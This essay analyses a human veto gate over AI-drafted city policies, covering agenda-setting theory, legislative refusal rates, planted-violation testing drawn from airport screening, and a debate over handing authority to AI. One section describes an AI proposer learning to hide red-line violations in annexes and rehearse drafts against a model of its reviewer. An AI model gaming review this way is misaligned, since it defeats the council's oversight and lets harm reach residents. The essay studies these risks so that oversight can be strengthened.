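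This led them to warn about "zero-base" budgeting, in which every programme's budget drops to nothing unless legislators renew it. Its supporters wanted to cut spending, but if the street repair budget falls to zero without a vote, the council in the example will accept $100 million, the full amount the department wants. Guaranteeing the department $40 million without any vote would bring the total down to $60 million. Expiry dates on policies have the same effect. A city that lets its rules for collecting water bills lapse every two years gives the finance office much more bargaining power each time.

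Romer and Rosenthal proposed testing this on school budgets in Oregon, where a district could levy a certain amount without asking voters. That amount was based on the district's 1916 spending, plus 6% a year, so some districts had a comfortable fallback and others had none, for reasons unrelated to their present needs. The model predicts that districts with a low fallback will spend more, whereas the fallback wouldn't affect spending if the median voter got what he wanted.

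For most proposals, the policy already in force is a reasonable fallback, because staff know how to apply it and residents have planned around it. For budgets, the council can use last year's figure adjusted for inflation. The proposer must not be able to make the fallback worse. In the model, the law fixes the fallback beforehand, but a finance office could stop enforcing the old late-payment rule in the spring and then tell the council in the autumn that it must choose between the AI's draft and no collection at all. If a department changes how it applies a policy, the council should treat the earlier practice as the fallback.

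Sometimes the policy already in force crosses a red line. For example, an old rule might let the utility cut off a whole building when the landlord doesn't pay, and the AI might draft a rule that gives the tenants 60 days' notice first. The draft still permits a cut-off, so the reviewer has to refuse it, which leaves the tenants under the harsher old rule. The council can adopt a safe default for each red line, such as "the supply stays on until the council decides otherwise", to replace any fallback that crosses the line. Without such a default, the reviewer should at least tell the council at once that her refusal leaves a violation in force.

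### When the proposer is unsure

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the agenda setter knows exactly which proposals will pass. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) drops that assumption. Its proposer knows only how likely the veto holder is to have each possible preference. The proposer can offer a menu of options, and the veto holder picks one or refuses them all.

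Suppose the city spends $20 million and the department thinks there is a 60% chance that the council wants 30 and a 40% chance that it wants 50. A council that wants 30 will accept at most 40. If ties again go to the department, its choices work out like this:

- An offer of 80 passes 40% of the time, so spending averages 44.
- An offer of 40 always passes.
- A menu of 40 and 60 also always passes. A council that wants 30 takes 40, and one that wants 50 takes 60. Spending averages 48.

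The menu is best for the department, and a council that wants 50 now gets 60 instead of 80. Kartik and colleagues prove that the proposer sometimes does best to let the veto holder choose any point between the current policy and the proposer's goal. This holds if the veto holder is less likely to want higher points in that range than lower ones. The council that wants 50 then gets 50, although it still cannot propose.

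A department that expects the council to be nearly as keen as it is may instead offer only $100 million and risk a refusal. When the proposer's best menu is a continuous range, the veto holder gets less choice if the proposer thinks the two want similar things, and more if the proposer is more averse to risk.

The council benefits from keeping private the least it would accept. That may become harder, because a department could give a model ten years of the council's minutes and votes and ask what the council would accept. When the council publishes a red line, it deliberately reveals a limit, since nobody can be expected to follow a secret one. But it doesn't have to reveal what it thinks of proposals that don't cross the line.

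A department can also find the largest budget the council will accept by making repeated offers. If it may return as often as it likes, it can start at 100 and come down by 5 at a time until the council accepts 80 at the fifth attempt, unless the council holds out for something lower. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, went on to analyse how a setter can exploit a sequence of elections. None of these budgets needs to cross a red line, so the city's limit on returns has to cover proposals the council votes down as well as those the reviewer refuses.

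The council can also demand several options, but it gains nothing if the department picks them, because the department can offer $80 million, $90 million and $100 million. If the council asks for a draft at every $10 million from $20 million to $100 million, one of them will be within $5 million of any amount it wants in that range. Producing nine drafts is very little work for the department. Reading them all in full would take the reviewer nearly 34 hours, but she can read one and have a simple program list where the others differ.

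Somebody outside the department can also write a rival draft. The agenda setter's power comes from the lack of competing proposals, and a council member's assistant can now ask a model to draft a $50 million budget as easily as the department can ask for an $80 million one. Ali's bargaining games pointed to the same remedy when the proposer kept ignoring a plan that would have helped everyone. This works only if the council's standing orders allow the rival draft onto the agenda, and the draft still has to pass the gate like any other.

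### How often legislatures refuse

If proposers know roughly what will pass, refusals should be rare. They are very rare in most systems where people can refuse rules drafted by someone else.

| Rules | Who can refuse | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| UK statutory instruments, the regulations that ministers make | Either House of Parliament, for most of them | 17 of 170,000 from 1950 to 2016 |
| EU delegated acts, which the European Commission makes under powers given by an EU law | The European Parliament or the Council of member governments | Roughly 1% or fewer of well over 1,000 since 2009 |
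| US federal rules | Both houses of Congress with the President's signature | 36 of 91,730 from 1996 to June 2025 |
| Swiss federal laws | Voters, if 50,000 people sign a petition within 100 days | About 40% of the laws that reach a vote, or about 3% of all eligible laws |

The British figure comes from a 2016 lecture by Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice, quoted in *the dangers of delegated legislation* (Hodder Education Magazines). It may be slightly too low. A minister warned in 2002 that nobody had gathered this information systematically until recently (Hansard, the official record of debates). The European and Swiss figures are round numbers.

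The American total comes from Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Congressional Review Act*, published by a group that wants Congress to refuse more rules. Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act* counts 42 cancelled rules by December 2025, and the White House's *Congressional Bill H.J.Res. 140 Signed into Law* (2026) reports another on 27 April 2026, for a total of at least 43. Ballotpedia also gives a higher total for rules issued, at over 109,000. On either set of figures, Congress has cancelled fewer than one rule in 2,000.

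The hypothetical reviewer, by comparison, refuses 7.75% of what she reads. That doesn't make her stricter than the House of Lords, because lawyers and officials spend months on a statutory instrument and usually know what Parliament would object to, while the city's departments submit whatever the model has written.

### Anticipation or neglect

A low refusal rate can mean that drafters anticipate the veto and remove whatever would trigger it, in which case the gate is working even though reviewers rarely refuse anything. It can also mean that nobody is checking the proposals. Telling these cases apart requires evidence other than the refusal rate.

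Swiss drafters have good reason to anticipate a petition for a referendum, since voters reject about four in ten of the laws that reach them. The government consults the cantons, the parties and the main interest groups on important bills before they go to Parliament, and a group that gets what it wants at that stage has little reason to collect signatures.

In most years when the United States Congress cancels no rules, it has little chance of doing so. Presidents are very unlikely to sign a resolution against a rule from their own administration, as American Action Forum explains, and Ballotpedia counts 17 such resolutions that presidents vetoed. Congress can therefore use the power mainly just after the White House changes parties, when it may cancel rules from the last months of the previous administration. It cancelled one rule in 2001, 16 during President Trump's first term, three in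 2021 and 22 in 2025.

There is good evidence that the Biden administration anticipated this. The next Congress turned out to be able to cancel rules issued from 16 August 2024 onwards, and the administration had finished its most important rules earlier that year, including limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles and power plants. For later rules, OIRA estimated the risk of cancellation before releasing them. The Regulatory Review finds that Congress cancelled two of the more than 100 major rules issued in the exposed period without a court-imposed deadline. Congress cancelled 11 others from that period by the usual route. Nobody had been able to plan for those refusals, because the rules had either come out under a court deadline or never gone through OIRA's review.

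Co-author Richard Revesz ran OIRA at the time, so he is assessing his own work. Congress may also have been unwilling to challenge some surviving rules, such as the requirement to replace lead water pipes, regardless of their timing. Still, neglect doesn't easily explain the comparison, since Congress was plainly looking for rules to challenge.

For the most important rules, though, the administration changed the date. If the city's reviewer is more lenient before a holiday, or if a new council will be stricter, departments will learn to change their dates too.

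A veto holder who expects to lose the veto by using it will refuse very little, however carefully she reads the proposals. Peers in the UK have held back in this way. In 2015 the House of Lords blocked cuts to tax credits, and the government threatened to curb its powers. The government asked a Conservative peer, Lord Strathclyde, to review those powers, and he considered but rejected removing the Lords from the process altogether. Parallel Parliament's *Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill* records a speaker in a later debate saying that the Labour Party, then in opposition, did not support any motion to block an instrument after that, even during Brexit.

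Peers' complaints about some instruments show that they do look at them. UK Parliament's *Non-fatal motion to object to the instrument tabled (House of Lords)* lists 133 motions to criticise an instrument without stopping it. UK Parliament's *Draft affirmative Question on motion to stop the instrument becoming law put* lists only 10 occasions on which the Lords decided whether to block a draft. Ministers also withdraw drafts. A withdrawal before a vote never counts as a refusal, although ministers may well withdraw some drafts because they expect one. The UK Parliament website shows a withdrawal in January 2026 but doesn't give the reason.

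The EU's low rate partly reflects how hard it is to refuse. The European Parliament needs a majority of all its members, present or not, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. In March 2019 the Council unanimously refused the Commission's list of 23 places with weak controls on money laundering, which included Saudi Arabia and four US territories. The Commission published a new method and adopted another list in 2020, without Saudi Arabia or the US territories. The new method may have justified leaving them out, but a drafter who had only learned which names drew objections would have left them out too.

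A city can look for evidence of both explanations in its own records:

| Evidence | If departments anticipate the veto | If nobody looks |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier versions of a draft | Staff removed clauses that crossed a line | Such clauses survive from the first version to the last |
| Drafts written in a hurry | The reviewer refuses more of them | She refuses no more of them |
| Her written reasons | They discuss particular clauses | They are short or repeat one another |
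| An outsider's rereading of passed drafts | Few violations | Many violations |

Only the rereading directly checks whether violations get through. But keeping the earlier versions takes little extra work, since the clerk already requires the prompts. Those versions would also show whether staff removed an offending clause or just moved it.

### A proposer that adapts to the gate

A drafter can avoid a veto by learning what the red lines forbid or by learning what the reviewer overlooks. Human drafters do some of both, but an AI proposer can adapt much faster. A developer might train the model further on drafts that passed. Staff might keep the prompts that led to approvals and share them with other departments, which adapts the proposer without changing the model. Or software might generate dozens of versions and submit the one most likely to pass. In each case the system gets better at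 getting drafts approved, but approval is an imperfect sign that a draft respects the red lines.

Suppose 12 of the city's 16 violations are stated openly in the drafts, and the reviewer catches all of them. The other four are in annexes, and she misses them. The city then adjusts the model to get more drafts approved. The model might stop crossing red lines, in which case she would refuse about 20 of the 400 drafts, all of them wrongly. Or it might put every offending clause in an annex, since such drafts have always passed. She would then refuse about 19, again all wrongly, and 16 violations a year would get through instead of four. Her refusals fall from 31 to about 20 in both cases, so in either case the finance office could report in good faith that its drafts had improved.

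Selection alone can move clauses into annexes without anyone intending it, because clauses there survive review and plainly stated ones don't. The proposer doesn't need to model the reviewer as someone to deceive, any more than the writer of a successful grant application does.

Rehearsal makes the problem worse. The limit on returns applies to drafts the reviewer has refused, but a department with software that imitates her judgements can test a hundred versions before submitting any. If ten versions of a violation each had an independent 25% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 94%, and good software would pick it out. Departments should therefore get the red lines, the reasons for past refusals and some worked examples, but not unlimited access to the flagging software or a model trained on the reviewer's decisions. This makes it harder for honest staff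 to check a draft, so the clerk could offer them one check per proposal.

The feedback should describe the proposal itself, and the reviewer's approval is a poor substitute for that. Whoever adjusts the model or its instructions should use:

- a careful reader's answer for each red line, whether or not the reviewer agreed
- wrongful vetoes that an appeal reversed, marked as acceptable
- missed violations that came to light later, even years after the vote
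- what the policy did once it took effect, such as how many homes lost water

The list should include wrongful vetoes because a model that treats every refusal as correct will also learn to avoid good policies. If the reviewer keeps mistaking payment plans for charges, the model will stop suggesting payment plans.

The scoring should also make hiding a violation worse for the proposer than declaring it. If an approved draft earns one point and a refused draft earns nothing, a proposer gains a point by hiding a violation in an annex instead of declaring it on the first page. Suppose an auditor rereads a fifth of the approved drafts, finds every violation in them and deducts a penalty for each. The penalty must then be more than five points for hiding a violation to score worse on average than declaring it. The city could also give a small bonus when the proposer correctly points out doubtful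 clauses in its own draft, which would save the reviewer time.

Auditing a fifth of 369 approved drafts by rereading them takes about 277 hours at the reviewer's pace and yields only 74 careful answers a year. The auditor may also have blind spots, and a model adjusted to the auditor's answers will adapt to those too. The city should keep some of the audited drafts out of the feedback, so that it can compare the model's results on checks the model has adapted to with its results on checks it hasn't.

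## Testing whether the gate works and is worth its cost

As with legislatures that almost never refuse, the number of vetoes is weak evidence of whether the city's gate works, because a low number can result from either careless review or better drafts. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that frequent corrections don't necessarily mean good oversight either, and recommends also looking at reasons, review times and individual cases. Only a count of zero shows that the gate isn't working. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing it.

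### Better measures than the number of vetoes

| Measure | In the hypothetical city | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of violations caught | 75% | Planted violations |
| Share of acceptable proposals refused | 5% | Appeals and planted harmless drafts |
| Time per proposal | 3.75 hours | The reviewer's log |
| Agreement between reviewers working separately | Each also refuses about a third of what the other refuses | A second reading |

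The city has to read the first two figures together, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every violation. Review time is easy to record but hard to interpret, because a draft can sit open on a screen for four hours without being read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which is about people who check the work of AI agents, splits the delay into three parts: from the agent's action to a flag, from flag to review, and from review to fix. With a similar split, the council could see whether its reviewer reads slowly or drafts wait weeks before they reach her.

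The agreement rate between reviewers is easy to misread when nearly every draft passes. Suppose a second, equally accurate reviewer reads all 400 drafts without seeing the first one's answers, and their errors are independent. They would give the same answer on 89% of drafts, but two people who each refused 31 drafts at random would agree on 86%. The overlap among refusals is more informative. The two reviewers would both refuse about 10 of the same drafts, while the random pair would share two or three.

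The overlap also allows an estimate of how many violations there were in total. If an appeal body confirms 12 of each reviewer's refusals as correct, and 9 violations are on both lists, the estimate is

12 × 12 / 9 = 16

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and seeing how many of those turn up in a second catch. The method undercounts violations when both reviewers overlook the same ones. In the earlier example, where an AI-written summary hid the offending clause in a fifth of the violations, it would estimate 12.8 violations and miss the 3.2 that no reviewer could see.

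### False threats in baggage screening

Planted violations avoid this problem because the city knows where they are. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested adding artificial signals to the work of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Airports now do this routinely. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. The screener presses a button if she suspects a threat and learns at once whether the image contained a planted one.

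The largest test of whether these scores are valid is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). It analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. Many of the screeners were also tested covertly by people who tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with better scores on planted images did better in the covert tests, and the odds of passing rose by nearly half for each standard deviation in score.

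However, screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests, a smaller share than they found of the planted images. Buser and colleagues warn that someone who catches 90% of planted images probably won't catch 90% of real threats. An earlier study had found a moderate correlation between scores on the two kinds of test in one data set and none in another.

Some of the gap may come from unconvincing planted images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. In a follow-up, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025),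 83 other screeners searched the same images and found threats more easily when they lay at an odd angle to everything around them. Correcting the angles would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%, so that flaw can't explain much of the gap.

Keeping the tests secret is harder. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the Transportation Security Administration hired a contractor to check its covert tests by repeating them at 40 airports. Screeners did worse than they had in the tests run by local staff. Officials suspected that screeners had been finding out about the local tests. One small airport struggled to find staff whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. The differences shrank after headquarters began discussing the results with local managers more often.

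Testing is useful only if someone acts on the results. Defense Daily reports that TSA inspectors submitted nine weaknesses found in covert tests to a process for fixing them, but that the process had not formally resolved any of them by September 2018.

Like the laboratory searches, this evidence comes from pictures, not policy texts. But regulators have begun to suggest similar tests for office work. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists "mystery shopping" (deliberately giving a reviewer misleading information) as an option for organisations whose staff review automated decisions.

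### Building a realistic plant

The easiest way to make a convincing plant is to start with a real draft and change one thing. In the customer accounts policy, for example, the city could take a version that guarantees a minimum water flow and delete the guarantee. The AI that wrote the draft should then smooth over the surrounding text, because a change in style could give the plant away. A lawyer who didn't build the plant should confirm that it crosses a red line. Otherwise, a reviewer who correctly approves the draft might be marked as failing the test.

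The planted violations should cover every red line and appear in places where a real one could hide, such as an annex, a definition, or a $50 charge that takes the running total past $120. The city also needs to keep replacing them. The TSA removes test images that nearly everyone catches and re-examines those that people keep missing, in case they are unrealistically hard.

Some of the planted drafts should be harmless but look like violations, such as a rule that mentions shut-offs only to forbid them. If the city planted only violations, a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing anything suspicious. Refusals of ordinary drafts are a poor measure of false alarms. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate false alarms at an airport because its system gave only the total number of rejected bags that contained no plant, and many of those bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids.

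Planted proposals should enter at the clerk's desk, so that the test covers the analyst and the flagging software as well as the reviewer. Somebody in the department then has to know about the test, because the analyst may phone the billing supervisor about clause 31. The city can probably trust no more than one contact per department to keep quiet.

### Keeping plants out of the law

When an airport screener catches a planted bomb, the software removes it and she inspects the bag again. A city needs a more elaborate procedure because a plant that slips through could become an ordinance:

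1. The city auditor enters each plant in a sealed register before submitting it.
2. After the reviewer's final decision, the auditor withdraws the plant and tells her what it was.
3. No cleared draft goes on the council's agenda until the auditor's office has checked it against the register.
4. The genuine draft behind the plant then goes through review in the usual way.

The ordinance that creates the gate should also void any text in the register, in case the check fails. The city should never plant anything in the emergency route, because measures there take effect before full review.

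Reviewers should know that planted violations occur, but not when or how many. The airport's screeners knew that their tests occurred. Secret tests would damage trust once someone discovered them, and a reviewer who expects a violation is more likely to look for one. Buser and colleagues mention that a screener who only ever meets planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system tells her it contains no plant. The auditor should therefore never confirm that a pending draft is genuine.

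The city should be slow to reward or punish anyone for these scores. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 plants per screener to separate better screeners from worse ones even roughly. They recommend a higher standard for decisions with consequences for the individual, and meeting it took between 159 and 324 plants in six months. A reviewer who sees 30 plants a year can still learn which kinds of clause she overlooks.

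### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose the reviewer catches all 30 plants. If her true miss rate is m, the chance of catching n in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that the result doesn't rule out, at 95% confidence, is the one that solves

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

For 30 plants this gives 9.5%, so she could still be missing nearly one violation in ten. To show that she misses fewer than 5%, the city needs 59 plants with no misses, or 93 with one miss.

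| Plants, all caught | Miss rate could still be | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 22.5 hours |
| 30 | 9.5% | 112.5 hours |
| 59 | 5% | 221 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 375 hours |

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a shortcut for the same calculation, which is to divide 3 by the number of cases. A University of York statistics note uses a stricter convention, which raises the limit for 30 plants to 11.6% and the number of plants needed for a 5% limit to 72. The city should choose its convention before it sees the results.

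The first row of the table matters because 30 planted violations spread over five red lines leave only six for each. A reviewer who caught all six planted water violations could still be missing 39% of real ones. For the red lines it cares about most, the city can combine several years of results, as long as neither the reviewer nor the drafting model has changed much.

A small test is much better at identifying a poor reviewer than at confirming a good one. Someone who misses a quarter of violations, as the city's reviewer does, would catch all 30 only about once in 5,600 attempts. If she missed 7, the city could conclude that her true miss rate was between about 10% and 42%, a wide range but one high enough that the city should clearly act.

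*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should not rely on the upper limit alone but should also use what they knew beforehand. Suppose the council gives its reviewer's earlier record the same weight as 16 plants with 4 misses. After 30 straight catches, her combined record is 4 misses out of 46, and the best single estimate of her miss rate is 8.7%. An upper limit of 9.5% then no longer looks cautious. The council should state its assumption openly, because it would have good reason to give the earlier record less weight if she had changed her method since then.

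### Auditing what she approved

Rereading a random sample of approved drafts can turn up kinds of violations that nobody thought to plant. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly proposes that AI companies record the defects in random samples of AI-written work, how serious they were, and whether anyone found them before or after release. The city could keep the same records for its ordinances.

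The difficulty is that so few violations are left to find. The reviewer approves about 369 drafts, 4 of which are violations. The chance that a random audit of 50 contains none of them is

(319 × 318 × 317 × 316) / (369 × 368 × 367 × 366) ≈ 0.56

so the auditor has about a 44% chance of finding any, provided she recognises every violation she reads. If she is only as good as the reviewer, the chance is about 35%. For a 95% chance with a perfect auditor, the sample would have to be 194 drafts, which takes nearly half a working year.

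A clean audit is therefore weak evidence. Even if the reviewer had let all 16 violations through, an audit of 50 drafts would miss them all about one time in ten. The city can improve the odds by sampling more heavily from drafts that have long annexes, concern essential services or were approved unusually fast. It then has to give those drafts less weight when it estimates the overall rate.

Using the same 50 readings on plants would measure her catch rate far more precisely. A sensible split might be 30 plants and 50 audited approvals a year, taking 300 hours in total. The city can run the plants before it lets the AI draft real policy, which is when Green would want the evidence.

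### When the gate pays for itself

Suppose the measurements confirm the example's figures. The gate stops 12 violations a year and costs the city 19.2 acceptable proposals. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, it pays if

12 × V > 19.2 × A

where V is the harm an average violation would do and A is the harm of losing an average acceptable proposal. The gate is worth having if V is more than 1.6 times A. A shut-off rule that leaves hundreds of homes without water easily passes this test. A rule that takes a household's yearly charges $5 over the limit may not.

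Several things move the threshold:

- **The reviewer's time.** If she costs $120,000 a year and an acceptable proposal is worth $10,000, V has to exceed $26,000, or 2.6 times A.
- **Appeals.** With the appeal body described earlier, the gate stops 10.8 violations and loses 1.9 acceptable proposals, so the threshold falls to about 0.18.
- **The council's own vote.** If the council would have voted down 6 of the 12 violations anyway, the gate deserves credit for only the other 6, and the threshold doubles to 3.2.
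- **Deterrence.** Some departments will remove violations before they submit a draft. This benefit never appears among the 12.

Appeals make the biggest difference and are the easiest to improve. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes the risks introduced by human intervention among those that oversight should reduce. A wrongful veto is an obvious example.

The average also hides differences in how much harm each violation causes. A gate that catches 75% of violations might prevent only a small part of the harm if the four it misses are the worst ones. The council should estimate V separately for each red line and drop any line where V is low.

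### If the AI becomes better than its reviewers

The threshold rises as the AI improves. If a better model crosses a red line only twice in 400 drafts, the same reviewer stops 1.5 violations and refuses 19.9 acceptable proposals, so V has to exceed 13 times A. Only about 7% of her refusals are correct. If the model's other drafts have also improved, each wrongful veto does more harm. With enough improvement, this becomes an argument for abolishing the gate, because people would mostly be replacing good policies with worse ones.

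AI company leaders argued over a broader version of this question in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent AI. They reason that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to let it decide is irrational and perhaps unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less once statistics show that the software is safer.

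Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Both reject the idea that better results are enough to justify a handover, but neither, as Mills quotes him, addresses the claim about lives saved.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, he thinks handing governance to AI is "a terrible idea" but letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug, is different, though his view is mixed even on such tasks. He accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control for commercial and political advantage, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed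 about the slogans.

His critics have some reason to be suspicious. Mills quotes him as saying in February that "life-critical" decisions should go to AI, and cites a 2024 essay where he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply didn't address his earlier remarks. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse, which is close to what Wang and Altman want.

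Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says that people in the industry expect AI to take over institutions because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). If a city drops its veto gate because it expects everyone else to do the same, it has not considered whether it wants the result.

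Amodei's distinction is useful for a veto gate because drafting an ordinance is a task, while giving it effect is governance. The comparison with cars also fits some red lines better than others. Everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, and the city can likewise check forecasts of household charges against what people later paid. If an AI forecasts those charges better than the auditor does, the city should use its forecasts. But measurement can't settle whether a payment plan for late bills matters more than a new library, and neither can how well a draft reads. *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026) argues that AI may give agencies better-looking justifications without better decisions, because it doesn't change officials' incentives.

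The argument from quality also has a gap. A model might propose a policy that crosses a red line because it correctly predicts that the benefits outweigh the harm. The council adopted the red line to rule out that trade, so vetoing the policy for crossing it isn't a mistake, even if average welfare would have been higher without the veto.

The reply based on consent would apply even to an AI that never made a mistake, just as a doctor who knows better than her patient still needs the patient's permission to operate. Residents have a reason to accept council rules they dislike because they can question the council, campaign against it and vote it out, none of which they can do to a model.

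But consent doesn't require a particular reviewer to read every draft. Residents never elected her, and they might reasonably prefer their council to adopt the 19 good policies she blocks. Accountability can also work without case-by-case review. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, think keeping someone accountable overall may matter more than reviewing each case. A named official could answer for everything the city's AI drafts and lose their job if it goes badly.

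The council can correct a mistake in parking fees the next month, but a later correction is a poor remedy for a family that has already spent a month without water. If the AI became clearly better than the reviewer, the council could reasonably limit her veto to the red lines that guard against harm it can't undo, and let software check the rest, with a named person in charge of it.
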